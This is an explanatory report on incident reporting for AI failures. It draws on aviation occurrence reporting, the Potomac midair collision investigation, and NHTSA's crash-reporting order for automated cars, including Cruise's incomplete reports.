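# Mandatory incident reporting for AI failures, civil and military

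## What an incident report is for

Incident reporting means telling a responsible body that something has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong. In many dangerous industries the law requires it. Airlines must report certain accidents to aviation authorities, hospitals must report the most serious injuries to health departments, and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions to their regulator. Governments have recently begun to require incident reporting for artificial intelligence too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China, the European Union, California and South Korea as having adopted, by November 2025, reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI (models with many different uses, such as those behind chatbots). In the United States, defence bills of 2026 address incident reporting for armed forces that use AI.

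A hypothetical case shows what there is to report and when. A hospital buys a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency so that radiologists read the worst ones first. The developer trained it almost entirely on images of people standing up. When a patient lies flat, air from a collapsed lung gathers at the front of the chest and leaves a fainter mark, which the model often misses.

Nobody at the hospital knows this. The weakness is a hazard, meaning a condition of a system or its use that could lead to harm. At this stage only the developer could report anything. A test engineer who split the results by patient position would see the gap, and could report the error rates and a warning, but no patient case. In January the hospital switches the model on in intensive care, where most patients lie flat. Wei and Heim call this a "situation", their term for a hazard in an environment where it can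 do damage. The hospital still doesn't know how badly the model performs there, while the developer may know the error rate but not which ward is using the model.

In March the model marks a film as routine although the lung has collapsed. A radiologist happens to open it early, sees the problem and phones the ward in time. That is a near miss, an event that caused no harm but could plausibly have done so. A report could include the film, the model's label, the software version and the fact that the error was caught by luck. In June the model makes the same error at night. The film waits five hours in the queue and the patient dies. This is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system's behaviour, malfunction or use causes harm. The hospital can report it as an AI incident only if somebody connects the death with the model, and on a busy night staff could easily mistake the wait for an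 ordinary delay.

Most of the incidents a hospital could learn from do no serious harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and a separate estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. Nobody has shown that AI failures follow the same proportions, but if the proportions are similar, a rule that requires reports only after a death would leave out most of the evidence.

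### Learning and accountability

Suppose the radiologist writes her report in March. The most useful thing she could say is that she and most of her colleagues on nights no longer check the films the model marks as routine. From that, the hospital could learn the cause of the June death three months before it happened. But a disciplinary panel or a plaintiff's lawyer could use the admission against her. If she expects that, she will write only that she re-read a film and informed the ward, and the hospital will learn very little.

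Incident reports have two purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means using reports to change products and procedures so that the harm does not recur. Accountability means holding someone responsible for the harm, through corrective orders or penalties, and deterring others. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), one of the reports that began the modern patient-safety movement, gave error reporting two functions and put holding providers to account first. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) listed five functions and warned that a system run mainly for accountability can frighten staff out of reporting. Wei and Heim found that a system can in theory serve both goals but rarely does, because the two tend to require opposite designs.

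A good deal of evidence suggests that fear discourages reporting. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of 110 articles on health care, counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, compared with 110 for the reporting process itself. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. These figures reflect what authors mention and what doctors expect they would do, so they do not measure how much legal protection would increase reporting. The fear also seems able to lessen over time. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, describes ambulance trusts where staff used to fear punishment for reporting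 but later felt that their employers supported it.

Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, as Wei and Heim note from research on cybersecurity. The X-ray developer, for example, could choose not to split its test results by patient position, and so find no hazard to report.

Accountability still matters, because the dead patient's family is owed an answer and the prospect of having to report can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful. They suggest that a government wanting both benefits may need two separate systems. Aviation also relies on a rule called just culture, which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence.

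### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices. The table applies these choices to two reporting channels at the hospital, one for learning from the March near miss and one for settling responsibility for the June death.

| Choice | Options | Learning from March | Answering for June |
|---|---|---|---|
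| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Stop the model missing the next collapsed lung | Decide who must answer for the death |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments report; companies, governments or independent databases receive | The radiologist, to a body with no power to punish | The hospital and the developer, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety, and rights if the errors fall unlawfully on one group |
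| Stage of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory, with a penalty for silence |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| Action afterwards | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, investigation or regulatory action | A blame-free investigation and a warning to other hospitals | An investigation, then a fine or an order to withdraw the model |

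In the row on incident type, safety means preventing the system from harming people, and security means protecting it from attack or tampering. If an intruder tampered with the X-ray model, that would be a security incident, and also a safety incident if a patient died as a result. The distinction affects how the report is handled, because publishing a hazard helps other hospitals, while publishing a security hole before it is patched helps other intruders.

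The policy goal influences most of the other rows but doesn't dictate them. For instance, a government could make near-miss reports compulsory, although Wei and Heim observe that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. They also note that there is agreement in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them.

A mandatory channel also needs a reporting threshold, which determines whether someone must report an event. A vague threshold makes evasion easier. When the US road-safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the fault in question. A threshold that is too low can easily produce more reports than the available staff can read. The World Health Organization mentions a single large hospital in the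 English Midlands that produces 30,000 reports a year.

Proposals for AI incident reporting have often skipped these decisions. Wei and Heim coded 30 articles from searches in 2023 and 2024, and only three dealt with all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory. Those two decisions strongly influence whether the radiologist writes the candid version.

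### Reports and investigations

A report is one party's account of an event, usually early and incomplete. An investigation is the work of finding out why the event happened. The radiologist's report would name the model as the cause. An investigator would pull every film from intensive care since January, compare the model's labels with the final diagnoses, interview the night staff and ask the developer for its test data. The investigator might then discover a second cause that no one had reported: when the hospital adopted the model, it dropped its rule that someone must read every intensive-care film within the hour.

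The World Health Organization says that a report seldom establishes what caused an incident, and that health services too often act on local opinion because they lack the people to investigate. It reprints a comparison by the safety researcher Carl Macrae, who writes that other high-risk industries expect reports to be inaccurate and rely on investigation for the full picture, while health care commonly tries to perfect the reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends an independent board to look for the root causes of significant AI incidents.

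An investigation prevents further failures only if somebody acts on it. A feedback loop is the path from a report through analysis to a change in the system or its use, followed by a check that the change worked. The hospital could take the model out of intensive care, have the developer retrain it on images of patients lying down, and measure the miss rate again before switching it back on. A memo asking radiologists to take more care would be cheaper, but the World Health Organization counts new guidelines, one-off training and alerts among the weaker ways to reduce risk.

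### Mandatory, voluntary and confidential reports

A report can be both mandatory and confidential. It is mandatory if the law or another authority requires it and can punish a failure to report, and voluntary if not reporting has no formal consequences. In a confidential system, a few trusted people know the reporter's name and can call back with questions. In an anonymous system, nobody but the reporter knows it, which gives more protection but makes follow-up difficult or impossible. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory systems for companies are either confidential or open.

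Mandatory rules mostly cover severe harm, so they would require a report of the June death but not of the March film. Voluntary schemes can cover the film, but they depend on goodwill. CSET found that relying on them in health care left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. It proposes running mandatory and voluntary reporting side by side and adding a third channel for the public and journalists, who may hear of harms that neither the developer nor the hospital has noticed.

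### The OECD's definitions

Any duty to report "AI incidents" depends on what the phrase covers. The most widely shared attempt at a definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, in a paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident, for the OECD, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

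- injury or other damage to the health of one or more people, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- damage to communities, the environment or property.

The OECD calls events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to such an incident "AI hazards". "Use" includes misuse and uses the developer never intended, so the June death would count even if the developer had told hospitals to keep the model out of intensive care. The word "indirectly" is also needed to cover this death, because the model contributed to it by putting a film in the wrong place in a queue.

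The OECD classifies near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim classify them as incidents, as does the World Health Organization, though it defines the term differently. Its near miss is an incident that never reached the patient, such as a nurse connecting the wrong unit of blood and noticing before the transfusion starts. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, that is a "no harm incident". A law requiring reports of "AI incidents" would therefore cover the March film under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's. Legislators have mostly narrowed the term further, to "serious" or "critical" incidents that each law defines for itself.

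### AI in military targeting

Armed forces use AI to choose targets in two ways that raise different reporting problems. An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks options for a person to approve. It might search drone footage and intercepted signals, then give an officer a list of trucks that are likely to be carrying ammunition, and the officer accepts or rejects each one. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. An example would be a drone that patrols an area and attacks any vehicle matching a stored pattern.

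The hospital's stages carry over fairly directly to decision support. The software's tendency to confuse water trucks with ammunition trucks is a hazard. An officer who notices the mistake and removes the truck from the target list has had a near miss, and the software may keep a record of the rejected proposal. An officer who has stopped checking is in the same position as the radiologist, but has far more to lose by admitting it. An autonomous weapon removes the approval step, and so removes the person most likely to notice an error before the strike and report it. The only remaining evidence is whatever the weapon recorded or transmitted and what people find on the ground.

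The civilian evidence on how to design incident reporting does not cover defence. Wei and Heim started with 22 safety-critical industries and kept the nine that met their criteria, including public information about the reporting system and good documentation of how it works. Defence and weapons were among the 13 they excluded.

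## Aviation: mandatory and confidential reports side by side

Aviation uses both mandatory and confidential reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics must report a long list of events to their employers, who pass the reports to a regulator. They can also report confidentially to a body with no power to punish them. Armed forces fly in the same airspace, so civil records include some military near misses. In January 2025 an Army helicopter struck an airliner near Washington, in an area where pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls for years.

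The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flight. Its Annex 13 covers accident investigation, and its Annex 19, on safety management, requires each country to set up a mandatory and a voluntary reporting system. The EU applies these standards through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014).

### What European law requires

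In aviation, incident reporting is called occurrence reporting. An occurrence is any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or could do so if not corrected, even if nobody is hurt. The duty to report applies to companies and to individuals: captains, controllers, airport safety staff, the people who design, build and repair aircraft, and the ground crews who fuel, load and de-ice them.

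The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the events that must be reported. Some entries, such as any rejected take-off, a hard landing or a bird strike, require little judgement about whether the event was dangerous. Others apply only if the event endangered someone or could have, for instance when a crew misreads what mode the automation is in. The list also includes any occurrence in which human performance contributed to an accident or could have, so people must sometimes report their own mistakes.

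Suppose a first officer types the wrong weight into the computer that works out take-off speeds, and the aircraft lifts off with very little runway left. The crew realise the mistake at noon on 1 March. The captain has 72 hours to tell the airline. If she reports at noon on 4 March, the airline has a further 72 hours, until noon on 7 March, to notify the national aviation authority. (If EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, certified the airline, the report goes to EASA instead.)

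On paper, European law makes the whole feedback loop compulsory. After the captain's report, the airline must analyse what happened. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the report, by 3 April. Final results are due, "in principle", within three months, by 4 June. The airline must also carry out the fix, monitor whether it works, and tell its staff what came of the analysis. If the authority thinks the fix is inadequate, it must make sure that the airline does more.

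Every stored report carries a risk classification, which the authority reviews, changes if necessary and endorses, using a scheme common to all EU countries. The classification depends on how bad an accident the event could plausibly have become and how much protection remained against that accident. A take-off that hurt nobody can therefore be classified as high-risk. The classifications help analysts with thousands of reports decide where to look first.

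National authorities keep names and addresses out of their databases. They must copy each report to the European Central Repository, which the Commission manages, within 30 days of entering it. Aviation regulators and accident investigators anywhere in the EU can search the occurrence data online. An airline or manufacturer has to apply for information, and normally gets details only about its own equipment and operations. It gets information about other companies only in anonymised form or as totals, unless it gives a detailed written justification. Each country publishes an annual safety review and may also publish anonymised reports.

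EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) states that the repository received more than 350,000 reports in 2024, the most in any year since 2016. Military operations are exempt unless they intersect with civil aviation; armed forces have their own accident boards.

In July 2026 the Commission added drone events to the list of reportable events, but only for drones whose design requires a certificate or a declaration. Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* (2026) sets out the new entries, which include a dangerous loss of the control link, flight outside the authorised area and a remote crew's dangerous misreading of the drone's automation. The Commission also added abnormal system behaviour caused by an information security incident, such as a malware infection. Papageorgiou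 (2026), in *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*, notes that this covers only cyber events that make a system behave abnormally and may affect safety. The changes took effect on 17 August 2026.

The amendment also shows a drawback of confidentiality. Under the 2014 regulation, authorities may use reports only to improve safety, so they cannot pass them to security agencies. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1821* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the Commission's reasoning, gives this as a reason for double reporting. Someone who reports a laser pointed at a cockpit must tell the safety authority and the security authority separately.

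### NASA's confidential channel

The American confidential scheme originated in a warning that reached one airline but not another. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and the controller had understood an approach clearance differently, and the crew descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

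The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, started a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots had reason to hold back, because the agency that would read their reports could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA sponsors it, but the reports go to NASA, which knows aviation well and has no power to discipline pilots.

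The FAA offers limited immunity to people who report incidents, under what pilots know as the ten-day rule. If a pilot breaks a regulation but sends NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Even when it waives the penalty, the FAA keeps its finding on the pilot's record. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes, which the scheme does not cover.

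A report has a detachable strip with the sender's name and telephone number. While NASA has the strip, an analyst can call the sender to ask what the crew saw or why they chose a particular runway. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it, so the pilot has proof of meeting the ten-day limit and NASA no longer has the name.

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the rest of the process. Specialists screen incoming reports and alert the organisations concerned to anything critical. They merge reports about the same event, remove details that would reveal who was involved (de-identification), and code the result for a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA also sends bulletins to the authorities, holds monthly safety calls and publishes a newsletter that airlines use in training,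 but it cannot order anyone to make changes.

In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year, and it fully analyses only some of them. The immunity also gives pilots a stronger reason to report when they think they may have broken a rule than when they have noticed something odd. The database is therefore a poor measure of how often things go wrong, though it is useful for learning how they happen.

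The European and American systems protect reporters in different ways. In Europe, most reports go to the reporter's employer and then to a regulator, and the law restricts what either may do with them. In the United States, confidential reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Europe has since added a confidential channel at EASA for alleging malpractice, which is closer to the American approach and accepts anonymous reports.

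### Just culture and its limits

A duty to report one's own mistakes needs a rule about when the reporter can be punished. The European Parliament and Council define a just culture as one that does not punish people for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Three protections give the definition legal force. An employer may not penalise staff because of information a reporter supplied. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use the contents of a report against its author or anyone it mentions. The state must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only through a report. In the take-off example, the airline could not demote the first officer over the captain's report.

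The protections do not apply in two situations. The first is wilful misconduct, as when a captain knowingly takes off overweight. The second is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. The person must have shown a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk and profoundly failed to take the care that the circumstances plainly required, and this must have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety.

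The ban on state proceedings is subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still act. It also covers only breaches the state learns of through a report. A state that has radar evidence of the same breach can proceed, although it cannot use the report against the pilot in administrative proceedings. Each country can choose whether to extend the protection to civil and criminal courts. Staff who think their employer has punished them for reporting can complain to a designated national body.

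### How strong is the evidence that reporting improves safety?

The evidence is weaker than aviation's reputation suggests. EASA treats a high reporting rate as a sign of a mature safety culture and gives a rate of 32 to 35 reports per 1,000 airport movements over the past four years, but it gives no accident figures alongside that rate. A rising count could mean that people have become more willing to report or that more is going wrong, and the total alone does not show which.

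The long fall in airline accidents is not enough to show that reporting prevents them, because airlines also adopted better engines, simulators, terrain warnings and collision-avoidance equipment over the decades in which reporting spread. Measuring reporting's share of the improvement would require comparing similar operators with and without it, and EASA offers no such comparison.

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that reports can identify a hazard before it kills anyone, as the United crew's account did in 1974. Reports can also change behaviour when they reach the right people. The NTSB describes a helicopter operator near Washington that changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. This example involves only one operator, with no measurement of the result, but it shows how reports should lead to safety changes.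 Most operators in the same airspace never got the information.

### The collision over the Potomac

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with PSA Airlines flight 5342 about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the collision was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001.

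The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the east bank of the Potomac that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the shoreline at the 200-foot limit passed about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it drifted over the river. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers relied on "visual separation", in which a pilot confirms seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. That night the Army instructor reported the traffic in sight without having positively identified the airliner. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

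Investigators then reviewed the existing records. The table lists what they found for the area around the airport. Some entries may describe the same events.

| Record | Close encounters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports involving helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | The airlines; ASIAS, an FAA-backed data-sharing programme |
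| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 reports, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
| NASA's ASRS | 33 reports, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 78 alarms telling pilots to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | The airlines; ASIAS |
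| Radar-based risk system | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
| Radar-based traffic analysis | 348 passes within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic organisation |

The 15,214 passes were recorded among 944,179 commercial flights in and out of the airport, and in many of them the helicopter pilot may have had the airliner in view and stayed clear, as the rules allowed. Only 85 came within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. Even so, people reported only a small part of what the radar recorded. The NTSB estimates that they filed more than 18 reports of close calls a year, while the radar recorded an average of 390 passes a month by the looser measure.

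Pilots and controllers also reported problems that later featured in the collision: helicopters above their permitted height, missing traffic warnings, and one controller handling helicopters and airliners at the same time. In a publicly available report from April 2024, an airline captain told NASA about passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from the controller, and asked for better separation along the river.

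### Why nobody acted

One problem was that nobody combined the records. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) says that after the crash, ASIAS supplied the first estimates of close encounters, that these conflicted with later estimates, and that no standard definition of such an encounter existed. The FAA had used one of its two radar systems mainly to study how efficiently traffic flowed, and had not used it to count close encounters or check whether helicopters kept to their height limits. Investigators later found that 260 of 523 flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the limit at least once.

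Between June 2022 and May 2025, the FAA's other radar system, which was built to find risk, flagged 874 events around the airport for review. Reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look up voluntary reports about the same event. They classified none of the 874 events as a near midair collision.

The alarm data understated the risk of a collision near the airport. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can advise pilots that traffic is near or instruct them to climb or descend. To avoid false alarms, its designers suppressed the instructions below 900 feet during descent. Analysts at ASIAS therefore saw some risk near bridges farther from the airport and none where the aircraft later collided. About half the airliners using the airport did not record the advisories for analysis. The airport had 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally,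 so it looked better than average by that measure alone.

The airline, PSA, saw little of this. It reviewed its pilots' reports and its own alarm data but had no access to the radar counts. Data it sent to ASIAS took three to six months to appear on the programme's displays. PSA had not identified a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter there.

The Army knew even less about its own flights. It did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. Defence Department policy required a programme to analyse flight recordings for safety, but nobody had funded it for these helicopters. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Until shortly before the collision, one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and could spend only half his time on flight safety.

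Fear does not seem to explain why the pilots did not file reports. Investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in the unit, and pilots said they felt comfortable raising concerns. They gave no reason for not filing. The NTSB cites research in which pilots blame the effort involved, worry about consequences, and doubt that reporting changes anything. A promise not to punish addresses only the worry about consequences. Helicopter pilots also often did not know they had triggered an alarm in another cockpit, because the FAA had no procedure for telling them.

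Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because some people had understood the danger for more than a decade. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group on helicopter traffic and proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. They raised the proposal again in later years, and members did not recall senior FAA managers explaining why it was not adopted. The group then asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" referred to movement on the ground. Its own rules required an annual review of the route, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done one.

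Controllers at the tower said they were comfortable using the voluntary system, but some other FAA staff feared retaliation. A safety specialist who waited until she retired to speak to investigators described events that should have triggered mandatory reports and didn't. The tower's staff had reported and analysed the hazard, but no manager decided to move the route. The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the FAA's failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk.

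### What the investigators recommended

Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to close that part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using runway 33 in either direction. The FAA removed the section from its charts three days later. The final report, in January 2026, made 50 new recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army.

Several of the NTSB's recommendations would repair the reporting system. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter in objective terms and publish a database of where they happen. It also asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near collision or alarm while the data still exist, so that a helicopter unit would learn of an airliner's alarm in time to investigate. It recommended that the Transportation Department's inspector general audit how air traffic facilities share safety data with outsiders, and that an independent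 panel examine safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organisation.

The NTSB recommended that the Army set up a programme to analyse helicopter flight data, survey pilots to find out why they don't report, and then make a plan to remove the obstacles to reporting. It also wanted flight safety to have its own staff and budget, separate from occupational health.

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. For years it had pressed the FAA to require cockpit equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns of nearby traffic. In November 2024 the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate and that it would not add to them for now. The collision happened about two months later. In the NTSB's simulation, such equipment would have first warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. Their actual warning came about 20 seconds before impact.

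## Automated cars and medical devices: AI products already under a duty to report

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which software was doing some or all of the driving. Because NHTSA can fine these companies and order recalls, they don't have the protection that aviation gives people who report their own mistakes.

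NHTSA's older reporting rules did not suit automated cars. The agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that manufacturers reported every three months, that they had to report a death only if somebody blamed a defect, and that the reports did not identify cars with automated driving. In June 2021 the agency issued a Standing General Order to 108 named companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order now names 106. It places no duty on drivers, owners or independent dealers.

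### Which crashes count

The order treats two kinds of automation differently. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (levels 3 to 5), such as the one in a driverless robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car does not have to hit anything itself. If it brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a wall, the crash counts as involving the automated car if someone alleges that the braking contributed.

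The system must also have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. If a driver switches off the assistance 20 seconds before hitting a cyclist, the crash is therefore still reportable. A crash also counts if the driver tried to switch the system on in that time, even if it did not engage. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control.

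The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which can come from the car's own data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. An allegation counts as notice even if the company doesn't believe it. If a carmaker first learns of the cyclist from a lawsuit eight months later, it has five days from then to report.

### The deadlines before and after 2025

NHTSA has relaxed the deadlines twice. At first, companies had one day to report any serious crash, including one where an air bag went off or a vehicle was towed. The second amendment gave them five days to report the less serious of these crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and abolished the one-day report.

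| Result of the crash | May 2023 to June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | One day, then an update within ten days | Five days |
| Air bag deployed | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days for automated driving; no report for Level 2 |
| Lesser damage, automated driving | Monthly, for every crash | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |
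| Lesser damage, Level 2 | No report | No report |

Companies must now update a five-day report by the middle of the following month if they learn something materially new about certain details, such as the severity of an injury. They no longer have to file a monthly report stating that nothing happened.

NHTSA (2021) defended the one-day report on the grounds that it needed prompt notice of crashes that might justify immediate follow-up. By 2026 it had concluded that the rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. Companies also tended to call the agency directly after a noteworthy crash. The case for allowing five days is reasonable if companies keep calling, but the order does not require them to.

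Anyone tracking the totals over time has to allow for these changes. For example, if a Level 2 car was towed after a crash with no injuries or air bag deployments, the crash counted in May 2025 but not in July.

The current order lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), estimates 9,574 reports a year, each taking two hours of work: 3,704 first reports on Level 2 crashes, 5,425 on automated driving, and 445 updates. The maximum penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

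### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the evening of 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing Market Street against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. Prosecutors said that the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, and that it did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024).

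The other driver mostly caused the first part of this sequence, but the dragging was a failure of Cruise's software, and Cruise left it out of its initial reports. According to NHTSA's consent order with the company, the narrative in the one-day report did not describe anything the car did after it first stopped. The ten-day report, which Cruise filed on 11 October, omitted the same information. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report under NHTSA's reporting order until 3 November, a month after the crash.

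By then, NHTSA had discovered the omission after watching video it had requested from Cruise, according to the agency's explanation quoted in SFist (2024). If it had relied on the written reports alone, it would have had a record of a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian and stopped.

The consequences came from several authorities:

- California suspended Cruise's licence to operate, and the company recalled its driving software.
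- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that it also had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet the agency every quarter.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company meets their conditions, here for three years.

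According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise maintained in the civil settlement that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith and had given further detail in four reports. That position is hard to reconcile with what it admitted to prosecutors six weeks later.

The penalties were small for a company owned by General Motors. The civil penalty was about 1% of the current maximum. Losing the right to operate in California probably hurt far more, but a state regulator imposed that because it considered the cars a danger to the public. The case is therefore weak evidence that fines under the order deter false reports. It is better evidence that a regulator needs the power to demand raw data, because the company that writes the report also chooses how much of the incident to describe.

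In 2026 several people asked NHTSA to require independent verification of reports. The agency declined, saying verification would delay the first notice and add to companies' costs. It prefers to treat reports as one source among several and to investigate when something looks wrong. That approach worked with Cruise, whose crash happened on a main street in San Francisco and badly injured someone. A misleading report about a minor crash on an empty road would be less likely to lead anyone to ask for the video.

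### Crash counts without miles

NHTSA does not ask companies how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Without that information, it is hard to judge safety from the number of crashes.

Suppose that in one year company A's cars drive 30 million miles and the company reports 60 crashes, while company B's cars drive 2 million miles and the company reports 12. A has two crashes per million miles and B has six, so B's crash rate is three times A's even though B reported one-fifth as many crashes.

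Now suppose A's cars transmit data after every crash, while B relies on customers to report crashes and hears about only half of them. B's real total is 24, or 12 per million miles, which is six times A's rate. And if A's cars mostly drive on motorways while B's drive in city centres, we cannot tell whose software is better even from the corrected rates.

The second problem is common with Level 2 cars, most of which belong to private owners. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a company with better crash data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. A carmaker could therefore appear safer by collecting less information.

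Growth in the numbers can mislead in the same way. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an analysis for NHTSA, found 1,493 separate crashes with automated driving engaged in the first four years of the order. The agency now expects 5,425 reports on such crashes every year. The second figure is a forecast of reports rather than a count of crashes, but the increase is large on any reading. Bigger robotaxi fleets would produce such an increase even if each car were becoming safer, and nobody can check from the order's data whether that is happening.

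The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, tried to compare driverless cars with human drivers using these records, but only about one in six was usable. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it excluded 25% because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. It excluded 78% of the rest as less severe than the crashes human drivers typically report to police. Dividing the raw total by an estimate of miles driven and comparing the result with police statistics would therefore make driverless cars look far more dangerous than a fair comparison would.

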